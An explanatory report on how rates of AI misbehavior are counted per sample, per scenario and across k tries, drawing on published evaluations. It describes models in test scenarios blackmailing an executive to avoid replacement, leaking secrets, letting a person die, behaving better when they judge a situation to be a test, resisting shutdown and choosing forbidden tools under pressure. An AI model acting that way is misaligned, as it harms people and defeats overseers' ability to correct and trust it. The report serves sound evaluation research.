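# How to count AI misbehavior: rates per sample, per scenario, and at least once in k tries

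## What does it mean to say that a model misbehaves in some percentage of cases?

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models for misbehavior by putting a model in a situation where it could lie to a user, help with a crime, cheat on a task or work around a restriction, and recording what it does. One run proves little, so they test many situations, often several times each, and report a percentage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls such a test a "propensity evaluation" in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whereas a capability evaluation measures how well it can do something.

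"10% of cases" can mean 10% of the runs, 10% of the situations, or a 10% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in some number of tries. These rates can differ because a model can behave differently each time it is run on the same situation.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls the draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens can also be picked. The model computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including the token just picked, so one unusual pick can change everything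 after it.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and that order depended on how many requests the server was processing together. Users cannot see the other requests, so the variation looks like chance to them. Once the company's engineers had rewritten the calculations to give the same sums at any load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

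For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, a small difference in wording can decide the outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The "check" run looked through a whole directory and solved the task. The study measured success at programming, but the same kind of divergence can lead an agent to cheat in one run and work honestly in another.

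Whether a model refuses a given request can also vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the requests got more than one label across the five runs at temperature zero, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. Some of the variation at temperature zero came from the labeling rather than the answers, which suggests that the labeler also affects the measured rates.

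### Samples, scenarios and judges

In this report, a *scenario* is one fixed test situation, either a prompt or a simulated environment with a task in it. The model starts from the same material every time, so a reworded prompt is a new scenario. A *sample* is one run of a model on one scenario. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether a sample counts as misbehavior.

These terms vary between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls a scenario a "task", a sample a "trial" and a judge a "grader". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a scenario a "test item" and a sample a "trial", and notes that some people call a test item a "sample", the opposite of the usage here. Inspect's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the documentation of a widely used testing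 tool from the UK government's AI institute, also uses "sample" to mean a scenario, and calls the repeats "epochs". Anyone who reads that a test had 500 samples should check whether that means 500 runs or 500 scenarios.

A program can judge misbehavior by checking for a specific event, such as a deleted file. This is cheap and consistent but misses anything the program's author did not foresee. Testers check other judges against human judgment, but people are slow and expensive, so most large tests of free-form answers use a model as the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to a single judge model along with the same set of answers. For one of the tested models, DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to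 37.5% depending on the version. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody can tell which figure is closest to the truth. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only about two percentage points. Judgments shifted far more for requests involving copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful, than for any other category.

The failure rate depends as much on what the judge is told to look for as on the wording. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took 9,000 answers from each of two models and counted failures under three definitions. When only harmful output counted, Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about four to one. Counting missing refusals as well raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, or about eleven to one. Adding gibberish raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 7.8% and lowered the ratio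 to about two and a half to one. These differences arise before anyone chooses how to add up the verdicts.

### A test is a grid

The results of a test form a grid, with a row for each scenario, a column for each sample, and a verdict in each cell. Broadwater's grid had 90 rows and 100 columns for each model at temperature zero. Larsen's had 876 rows and 20 columns. Zhang's had 400 rows and one column, because each model answered each request once.

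Running each scenario once lets testers cover many scenarios with few runs, but it cannot distinguish a scenario in which the model always misbehaves from one in which it happened to misbehave on that run. Running one scenario many times gives a precise rate for that scenario but no information about any other. With a fixed number of runs, testers have to choose between covering more scenarios and repeating each one more often.

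Here are two invented models, A and B, each tested on ten scenarios with ten samples per scenario. An X marks a sample that the judge counted as misbehavior.

```
               Model A       Model B
Scenario 1     XXXXXXXXXX    ..X.......
Scenario 2     ..........    .......X..
Scenario 3     ..........    X.........
Scenario 4     ..........    .....X....
Scenario 5     ..........    .........X
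Scenario 6     ..........    ...X......
Scenario 7     ..........    ......X...
Scenario 8     ..........    .X........
Scenario 9     ..........    ........X.
Scenario 10    ..........    ....X.....
```

Each model misbehaved in 10 of its 100 samples, so each has a *per-sample rate* of 10% (some papers call this the attempt-level rate). An X appears in one of model A's ten rows and in all ten of model B's. The *scenario share*, the fraction of scenarios in which the model misbehaved at least once, is therefore 10% for A and 100% for B.

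Model A misbehaves every time a user meets scenario 1, however often they retry, and never in the other scenarios, so its developer has one concrete thing to investigate. Model B can misbehave in any scenario, but a retry will usually give a good answer, and its developer has no obvious place to start looking for the fault. Yet any single column of the grid contains exactly one X for either model, so a tester who ran each scenario only once would have reported 10% for both and couldn't have told them apart.

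### The rate inside one scenario

A and B differ in their *within-scenario rates*. The within-scenario rate is the probability that one sample of a given scenario misbehaves, usually written p_i, where i is the number of the scenario. For A, p_1 is 100% and the other nine rates are zero, while for B all ten are 10%.

Strictly speaking, those are the fractions in the grid, and p_i is the underlying probability, which ten samples estimate only roughly. The next section explains how to estimate it. B's grid is also more even than chance would usually produce. If a model had a 10% chance of misbehaving in every scenario, ten new samples per scenario would leave about a third of the rows with no X, while some rows would have two or three.

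In real tests, each scenario has its own rate. For success rates, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that might pass one task 90% of the time and another 50%. In 20 runs, one request for harmful instructions in Larsen's set drew three refusals, nine partly helpful answers and eight fully compliant ones. Its within-scenario rate is 40% if only full compliance counts as misbehavior and 85% if partial help counts too. Those 20 runs also mix four temperatures, and the rate could well differ at each of them, so a value of p_i applies to a scenario run with particular settings.

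A model therefore has a distribution of within-scenario rates, one for each situation it could face, and every headline percentage summarizes that distribution. The per-sample rate is the distribution's average, provided that each scenario gets the same number of samples. Very different distributions can have the same average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example from ordinary capability tests. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and one with logical arguments to check. Results on the table task varied less within each question but more between questions than results on the logic task, so the table task was closer to model A's pattern and the logic task to model B's. Such differences between scenarios are called *heterogeneity*. Later sections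 cover cases in which almost all the misbehavior occurs in a few scenarios.

The summary also depends on which scenarios are in the test. NIST separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to misbehavior. Model A's 10% applies only to the ten scenarios chosen for the test. Its rate in everyday use could be close to zero if no user will ever meet scenario 1, but would be at least 50% if scenario 1 is what half of all users ask for.

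### Two meanings of "per-scenario rate"

People use "per-scenario rate" to mean either the rate inside one scenario, which for model B is 10%, or the share of scenarios affected, which for model B is 100%. Broadwater reports both kinds of figure, as the average failure rate per prompt and the fraction of prompts with no failures, and gives them separate names. Many summaries distinguish them less clearly. From here on, this report calls the rate inside one scenario the within-scenario rate and the fraction of scenarios affected the scenario share, and uses "per-scenario rate" only in quotations.

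A scenario share needs a stated rule for when a scenario counts as affected. Usually, a scenario counts if at least one of its samples is bad. If more than half of the samples must be bad, model A still scores 10%, but model B drops from 100% to zero. Larsen's "flip rate" is the percentage of prompts whose label changes between runs, so it measures inconsistency rather than the share of scenarios affected. Model A would have a flip rate of zero, even though it always misbehaves in one scenario, because its behavior in each scenario never changes between runs.

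Under the usual rule, running more samples per scenario can also raise the share but never lower it, because each extra run is another chance to catch misbehavior. A scenario share is therefore close to meaningless unless the number of samples is reported with it.

### Three measures in plain words

The per-sample rate is the chance that a run picked at random from the test contains misbehavior. It is useful for estimating how much misbehavior to expect in total, provided the mix of scenarios resembles real use.

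The scenario share is the fraction of tested scenarios in which the behavior occurred at least once. It measures how widespread the behavior is across scenarios, but not how often it occurs within an affected scenario.

The *any-of-k rate* is the chance that at least one of k tries at the same scenario is bad, averaged over the scenarios. It suits cases where someone can keep trying, or where the same situation recurs and one bad outcome can do damage. For model A the rate is 10% for any k, because the model never misbehaves in nine of the ten scenarios. For model B it starts at 10% and rises with each additional try.

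The *all-of-k rate* is the chance that all k tries show the behavior. Model A's rate would again stay at 10%, while B's would shrink toward zero as k grows. Capability testing also uses the at-least-once and all-of-k rates, but to count successes. Bjarnason and colleagues describe at least one success in k tries as the optimistic bound and success in all k as the pessimistic one. For misbehavior the roles swap, so the at-least-once rate is the pessimistic bound.

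## How are the rates calculated from the same runs?

Each row of the grid is one scenario. For scenario i, the testers collected m_i samples, and the judge counted c_i of them as misbehavior. The obvious estimate of the within-scenario rate p_i is c_i/m_i, so 3 bad samples in 20 give 15%. These two counts for each scenario are enough to calculate every measure introduced so far.

### Pooling samples or averaging scenarios

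The per-sample rate is the sum of all the c_i divided by the sum of all the m_i. The *scenario-weighted mean* is the average of c_i/m_i across scenarios, so every scenario counts equally. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the two are equal when every scenario has the same number of runs. When the numbers of runs are unequal, the two can differ widely.

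Suppose the testers of model A, the invented model that always misbehaves in scenario 1 and never elsewhere, run scenario 1 another 90 times to make sure. Scenario 1 now has 100 bad samples out of 100, and the other nine scenarios have none out of ten each. The pooled rate rises to 100/190, or 53%, even though the model hasn't changed. The scenario-weighted mean is still 10%.

Unequal counts arise easily, because some runs crash and testers run more samples of whatever seems suspicious. People attacking a model often stop as soon as they succeed, and that distorts c_i/m_i itself. Say a scenario has a within-scenario rate of 50% and the testers run it until the first bad sample. Half the time they stop after one run and record 100%, a quarter of the time they stop after two and record 50%, and so on. On average they record 69%. Fixing the number of samples in advance avoids the problem. If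 the counts have to differ, the scenario-weighted mean is usually safer, because it does not depend on how the testers divided their runs among scenarios. Pooling makes sense when the counts match how often each scenario comes up in real use, as they would in a random sample of real conversations.

Tests in which someone tries to make a model misbehave usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), and papers calculate it in different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of violating responses by the number of responses evaluated, which gives a pooled rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe another common version, which counts a harmful request as a success if the judge rules that any of up to K responses to it succeeded. This gives a fraction of requests, which can be much higher than the pooled rate from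 the same runs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that comparing mismatched ASRs is like comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year survival rate under another.

### At least one bad sample in k tries

The standard way to estimate an any-of-k rate comes from code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems and measured how often at least one of k samples passed a problem's tests, a rate it called pass@k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

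The simplest method is to generate exactly k samples per problem and check whether any of them passes. That yields a single yes or no for each problem, which is a noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 samples per problem, for values of k up to 100, and used this formula:

```
any-of-k estimate = 1 - C(m-c, k) / C(m, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. For Codex, c was the number of correct samples. The same formula works for misbehavior if c is the number of bad samples instead. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, apply it to attacks on coding agents.

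C(m, k) counts the possible groups of k samples from the m taken, and C(m-c, k) counts the groups with no bad sample. C(m-c, k)/C(m, k) is therefore the fraction of groups with no bad sample, and one minus that ratio is the fraction with at least one.

One row of model B has m = 10 and c = 1. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups of five, and 126 of them leave out the bad sample, so the estimate is exactly 50%. (A quicker way to see it is that the group takes five of the ten samples, so the bad one has an even chance of being among them.)

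If the within-scenario rate is p, the chance of at least one bad sample in k independent tries is 1-(1-p)^k. Using the observed rate of 10% as p gives 1-0.9^5, or 41%, for five tries. That would be the right answer if p were known to be 10%, but the testers know only c, which changes from one set of ten samples to the next. The table shows what they could see if p really is 10%.

| Bad samples in ten | How often this happens | Any-of-5 estimate | Shortcut |
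|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 97.6% or more | 92.2% or more |
| **Average over all sets** | | **41.0%** | **34.9%** |

The estimator averages out to the true 41%, which is what statisticians mean by *unbiased*. The shortcut averages 35%, so it is biased low.

If you pick any k of the m samples before looking at the results, the chance that all k are good is (1-p)^k. This holds for every group of k, so the fraction of groups with no bad samples also averages (1-p)^k. Chen and colleagues explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing k samples from the observed ones with replacement. It can draw the same good sample twice, and the repeat gives no new chance of finding a bad one. They found that the gap does not fully close even when m is more than five times k.

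An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate for any given row. Every row of model B's grid gives 50%, so the whole grid does too, but a model with a true rate of 10% everywhere would have an any-of-5 rate of 41%. The grid gives a higher figure because it is so even that it has no clean rows, which would normally pull the average down. The estimate is also rough when k is close to m. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends taking at least two to four times as many samples as the largest k.

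The any-of-k rate for a whole test comes from applying the formula to each scenario and then averaging the results. Reversing these steps can give a different rate.

### Why k cannot exceed the number of samples

The formula has no value when k is larger than m. For example, ten samples contain no group of eleven. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that no other formula can overcome this limit in general, even with an unlimited number of scenarios.

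The any-of-k rate depends on the average of (1-p_i)^k over the scenarios. Expanding that expression gives terms that depend on the averages of p_i, p_i^2, and so on up to p_i^k. With one sample per scenario, you can estimate only the average of p_i. With two, you can also estimate the average of p_i^2, which is how often both samples are bad. In general, m samples per scenario let you estimate the averages up to p_i^m and no higher. Adding scenarios makes those estimates more precise but doesn't let you estimate the averages of higher powers. For example, you can't distinguish models A and B with one sample per scenario, even though their any-of-2 rates are 10% and 19%.

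Singh and Singh took a public set of 10,000 runs per problem by Llama 3 models and worked out what a tester with only 16 runs per problem could conclude about 1,000 tries. On a set of competition programming problems, 16 runs were compatible with solving anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7% of the problems at least once. The full data put the figure at 28.7%. On a set of math problems, the share that the larger model would still fail to solve after 1,000 tries could have been anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, and the actual figure was 3.1%. With 64 runs per problem, that range shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%, so running each scenario more times can narrow the estimate quickly. The improvement isn't always this large, because the width of the range depends on the whole pattern of within-scenario rates.

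Some limits hold without any model of the data. When k is larger than m, the any-of-k rate cannot be lower than the any-of-m rate, and an inequality that Singh and Singh prove implies that it cannot be higher than 1-(1-r)^(k/m), where r is the any-of-m rate. If the any-of-10 rate is 20%, the any-of-100 rate is between 20% and 89%, before allowing for sampling error.

Anything narrower depends on an assumption about how the rates vary between scenarios. The most common approach fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k and extends it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several problems with this approach. The estimates for different k are not independent, because they come from the same samples. Some are also noisier than others, and the true curve may not have the assumed shape. A more careful alternative assumes that the within-scenario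 rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. When Singh and Singh tried this alternative on a set of grade-school math problems, it understated the share left unsolved after 1,000 tries by a factor of more than 85. A safety report that includes a number extrapolated in either way should label it as a forecast.

### All k tries bad

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a separate estimator for the all-of-k rate in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents. The agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and a business wants them to get the same request right every time. The test therefore measures how often all k tries succeed, a rate called pass^k. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries.

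```
all-of-k estimate = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

The all-of-k estimate is the fraction of groups of k samples in which every sample is bad. If a scenario has 8 bad samples out of 10, then 56 of the 252 groups of five are entirely bad, and the all-of-5 estimate is 22%. This estimate also has a shortcut, raising c/m to the power k, which gives 0.8^5, or 33%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is biased high. It is equivalent to drawing samples with replacement, so the same bad sample can be picked again, and the repeat is certain to be bad. At k = 1, the any-of-k and all-of-k estimates both reduce to c/m.

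The any-of-k rate for misbehavior is one minus the all-of-k rate for good behavior, because a set of k tries either has at least one bad try or is all good. For example, if an agent has a pass^8 of 90% for a safety rule, meaning a 90% chance of following it in all eight tries, its any-of-8 rate for breaking the rule is 10%. The conversion works only if every sample counts as good or bad, with no third category for crashes or unclear answers.

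### The number of tries inside a scenario share

When k equals m, the number of samples taken per scenario, the only possible group of k samples is the full set. The any-of-k estimate is then 1 for a scenario with at least one bad sample and 0 for any other. Averaging these estimates across scenarios gives the scenario share under the "at least one" rule, so that share is an any-of-k rate with k equal to the number of samples the testers happened to take.

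This identity explains why the share rises with the number of samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* that researchers who use pass@k usually set m equal to k to reduce computation. Many published any-of-k rates are therefore scenario shares.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They sent the same 50 harmful requests, with their wording unchanged, to Llama 2, an older open model. In the baseline of their main benchmark, none of the 50 requests succeeded. When they collected 100 responses to each request, half of them did, by the verdict of the same judge model. (Judge errors also have more chances to count when there are 100 responses.)

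If some scenarios have more samples than others, a scenario share mixes several values of k. Averaging the any-of-k estimates at a single k, no larger than the smallest m_i, avoids this and still uses every sample.

The results differ under a stricter rule that counts a scenario as affected only if more than half of its samples are bad. For example, a third invented model is tested on ten scenarios, and its within-scenario rate is 80% in one scenario, 10% in four and 1% in the other five. The table gives the expected share of affected scenarios under each rule.

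| Samples per scenario | At least one bad | More than half bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 28.8% | 9.8% |
| 25 | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| 101 | 81.9% | 10.0% |

As samples are added, the "more than half" share settles at the fraction of scenarios whose within-scenario rate is above 50%, which is one in ten in this example. Adding samples makes the share more accurate but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. The "at least one" share rises toward the fraction of scenarios whose rate is above zero. That fraction can be close to 100%, because a model that picks its tokens at random may have some tiny chance of misbehaving in almost any scenario. In this example it is 100%, and the share is still below that at 101 samples per scenario.

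The "more than half" rule is stable, but with enough samples it counts a scenario as clean even if the model misbehaves 40% of the time, and few people would call that clean. Any cutoff has this problem with rates just below it, so testers have to choose one based on how much misbehavior they consider tolerable.

Liu and colleagues made the cutoff adjustable. Their measure, G-Pass@k, is the chance that at least a chosen fraction of k tries succeed. It becomes the any-of-k rate when the fraction is close to zero and the all-of-k rate when the fraction is one. They ran models 48 times on each problem in a set of competition math problems and used k = 16. DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.5% when half the tries had to be right, 49.9% when three quarters did and 35.0% when all sixteen did. The same measure would work for misbehavior, although two scores are comparable only if they use the same k.

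### Tries at one scenario and draws across many

"At least one occurrence in five tries" can also refer to five people each using a model once, in five different situations. If each situation is a random draw from the same mix of scenarios, each run's chance of misbehaving is the mean of the within-scenario rates. The chance of at least one occurrence in k such draws is 1-(1-mean)^k, which depends only on the mean and k, not on how the rates differ between scenarios.

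Models A and B each have a 41% chance of misbehaving at least once in five random draws. In five tries at a single randomly chosen scenario, B's chance is still 41%, assuming its underlying rate is 10% in every scenario. A's chance is only 10%, because A can misbehave only if the chosen scenario is scenario 1.

The formula 1-(1-mean)^k also gives the *even-spread prediction*, the any-of-k rate we would see if every scenario had the same within-scenario rate. The real any-of-k rate can never exceed this prediction, and it falls below it when rates differ between scenarios. Those differences raise the all-of-k rate above what it would be if every scenario had the same rate.

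The gap can be large. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard for it, the agent would have solved 88% at least once in five tries and 0.5% in all five. The actual estimates were 52.9% and 15.5%, because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were close to impossible. The single-try rate doesn't show that variation.

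Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting the overall mean into formulas such as 1-(1-mean)^k generally doesn't give the any-of-k rate for repeated tries. The calculation is right when each try draws a scenario at random, provided the scenarios in the test occur in the same proportions as in real use.

### What has to be independent

The simple averages require the weakest assumptions. If every sample of a scenario has the same chance p_i of being bad, c_i/m_i is right on average even when the samples are related to one another, though it is less precise. The same is true of the scenario-weighted mean, and of the pooled rate when the testers fix the sample counts in advance.

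The any-of-k and all-of-k estimators also require the samples of a scenario to be independent draws with the same p_i. Suppose a faulty test program stores the first answer and returns it nine more times. A scenario with a rate of 10% will then show ten bad samples one time in ten and none otherwise. The average of c/m is still 10%, but the any-of-5 estimate also averages 10%, although five independent tries would have a 41% chance of at least one bad answer. Mixing settings causes a milder problem. An any-of-k rate calculated from all of Larsen's runs, which used four temperatures, would describe a user whose temperature changes at random between tries.

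People also get the columns of the grid wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes setting m to the number of test cases a single program has to pass, when it should be the number of programs the model wrote. Treating ten rewordings of a prompt as ten samples of one scenario is a similar error.

Even with clean data, the estimate applies only to independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads each refusal and changes the next request in response. Such an attacker's real chance of success could be well above the any-of-k rate.

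The scenarios have to be independent of one another to support a claim about the wider population of similar situations, but not a claim about the tested scenarios alone. For the wider claim, repeated runs can't replace additional scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulated test of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, which had an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for the runs coming from only 20 tasks raised it to 7.3 points, and most of that error would remain however many times the testers reran the same tasks.

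## What is being counted in the best-known misalignment results?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of a simulated office test, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Each figure comes from 100 samples of a single scenario. Other well-known misalignment tests run hundreds or thousands of scenarios once or twice each, so their percentages measure misbehavior across many scenarios and aren't directly comparable to the blackmail figures.

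### One scenario, a hundred samples

In Anthropic's test, the model works as an email agent for a fictional company and can send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions are to serve American interests. The emails it reads show that the company is turning away from that goal, that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace the model with another one the same day, and that Johnson is having an affair. If a model in a situation like this chooses harmful actions by itself, Anthropic calls this *agentic misalignment*.

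The numerator is the number of runs that the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with some help from text matching, classified as blackmail. It leaves out other bad behavior. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Johnson's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated security alert, which Anthropic presents as an example of what models did when they didn't blackmail.

The denominator is 100 runs on the same material, which is one row of the grid, so 96% is a fairly precise within-scenario rate. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) is 90% to 98% for Opus 4 and 71% to 87% for GPT-4.1.

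However, Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting the scenario's prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the harmless options, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. The rate is therefore probably closer to the highest they could find than to a typical one. Because they tuned the scenario on Claude models, it is also an uneven basis for comparing developers. Anthropic acknowledges that a similar search aimed at other companies' models might find scenarios in which those models misbehave and Claude does not.

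The 96% therefore supports the claim that Opus 4 would blackmail someone, and would do so almost every time in this setup. It doesn't measure how many situations would lead the model to do this. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behavior in real use.

### How far one model's rate moves

Anthropic also ran variants of the test, again with 100 samples each. The rates for three of the 16 models show that results from one scenario do little to predict results from another.

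| Scenario | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | 96% | 80% | 65% |
| Blackmail, with the threat only | 86% | about 0% | 1% |
| Leaking secret documents, with the goal conflict only | 57% | 99% | 4% |
| Letting the executive die, with both | 65% | 54% | about 0% |

GPT-4.1's rate of harmful behavior falls from 80% to about zero when the goal conflict is removed, and is 99% when the harmful act is a leak. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

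In the leak scenario, Anthropic gave Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's plans. The leak rates were 2%, 9%, 18%, 20%, 26%, 57%, 60% and 84%, an average of about 35%. The scenario share is 100% if one leak is enough for a goal to count, and 38% if more than half the samples must contain leaks. Anthropic's summary, that any of the eight goals was enough to produce leaks, uses the one-leak threshold, so it depends on the number of samples. With ten runs per goal instead of 100, the 2% goal would have produced no leaks about four times in five.

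Small changes to the instructions can also change the rate a lot, so "the blackmail scenario" is a family of scenarios with very different rates. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. In another version, the instructions told the model to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. It concluded that it was in a test three times as often as it concluded that the situation was real. Even if it had blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, its overall rate would have been under 30%.

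In 2026, other researchers extended the test to 22 models from nine developers, using the blackmail, leak and death scenarios with up to five versions of the instructions. They ran about 70 combinations 100 times each, for about 7,000 responses. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but leaked in 49% of runs. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% and let the executive die in 4%. An added safety instruction cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate from 95% to 10%, but cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's only from 99% to 64%. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs, compared with 80% in Anthropic's test. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty, so some of it may come from differences in the setup, such as using GPT-4o as the judge.

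Five newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0% or 1% in every combination the researchers tried. That is a real change from Opus 4's 96%, but the new figures have the same limits as the old one. Zero bad runs in 100 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the result covers only a few scenarios that have been public since 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the five, identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs, so its zero may reflect better behavior, recognition of the test, or both.

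### A hundred scenarios, one sample each

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Bloom*, Anthropic's open-source tool for measuring how often a chosen behavior appears across many situations. A researcher describes the behavior, and an evaluator model invents scenarios meant to bring it out. The evaluator then plays the user and simulates any software tools while the tested model responds. A judge model reads each finished conversation, or *rollout*, and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared.

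The main metric is the *elicitation rate*, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. In the published results, each set of rollouts (a "suite") has 100 distinct rollouts, so the tool covers many scenarios but samples each one only once. The rate per sample is therefore also the share of scenarios that reached that score, and 30% could mean that 30 scenarios always trigger the behavior or that all 100 trigger it 30% of the time.

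The cutoff at 7 discards some information because a rollout scored 6 counts the same as one scored 1. Gupta and colleagues found that their preferred judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed with human labels most consistently at the low and high ends of the scale. This is some reason to trust a cutoff more than the exact scores. They also report the average score as an alternative.

The evaluations covered 16 models and four behaviors, and the rates for the four don't all measure the same kind of thing. For "self-preservation", the evaluator creates a situation where the model might resist a shutdown. For "instructed long-horizon sabotage", the evaluator instructs the model to carry out a hidden harmful task, so a high rate shows that the model can and will follow such an order, not that it would sabotage anything unprompted.

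Gupta and colleagues generated three suites for each model and behavior, and their error bars show the standard deviation of the three rates. A new suite can contain new scenarios, and the evaluator adapts to what the tested model writes. The bars therefore combine several sources of variation, including the scenarios, the conversations and the judge's scoring.

Suppose the true rate is 30% and each rollout uses a freshly drawn scenario. Chance alone then gives the suite rates a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. This is true whether the within-scenario rates are all 30% or a mixture of 0% and 100%, because one rollout from a random scenario has a 30% chance of showing the behavior either way. The length of the bar therefore can't be used to infer how the behavior is spread over scenarios. Three values are also very few for estimating a standard deviation, and in this example the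 bar could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points.

The error bars don't reflect the effect of anything that stays the same across the three suites, such as the description of the behavior, the evaluator model and the judge. These choices can matter more than chance. When Gupta and colleagues changed which model ran the conversations, the gap between a normal model and one with a deliberately added quirk shrank from about six points on the 10-point scale to one. When they varied how much reasoning the evaluator did, several Claude models changed places in a ranking for bias toward their own work, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased throughout. They advise people to cite a Bloom result together with its configuration file, which is sound advice because the percentage is an average over the scenarios that this configuration happens to produce. The percentage is useful for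 comparing models tested in the same way, but it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter the behavior.

In a separate experiment, they ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios consistently brought out the behavior, some consistently did not, and those with middling average scores varied a lot from run to run. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because an average close to 1 or 10 requires five similar scores. It is still informative that both consistent groups exist, which the main benchmark could not have shown.

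### One run with many chances to fail

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, built 979 scenarios in which an agent has to complete a task with either a safe tool or a harmful one that the instructions explicitly warn against using. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its own fault. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that put increasing pressure on it to finish the job. There are six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a threat to the agent itself, which makes 5,874 combinations of scenario and pressure.

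Scale AI's *PropensityBench* leaderboard defines the propensity score as the proportion of scenarios in which the model chooses the harmful action. In the November 2025 results, scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average across twelve models was 46.9%, but most safety-trained models scored close to zero without pressure.

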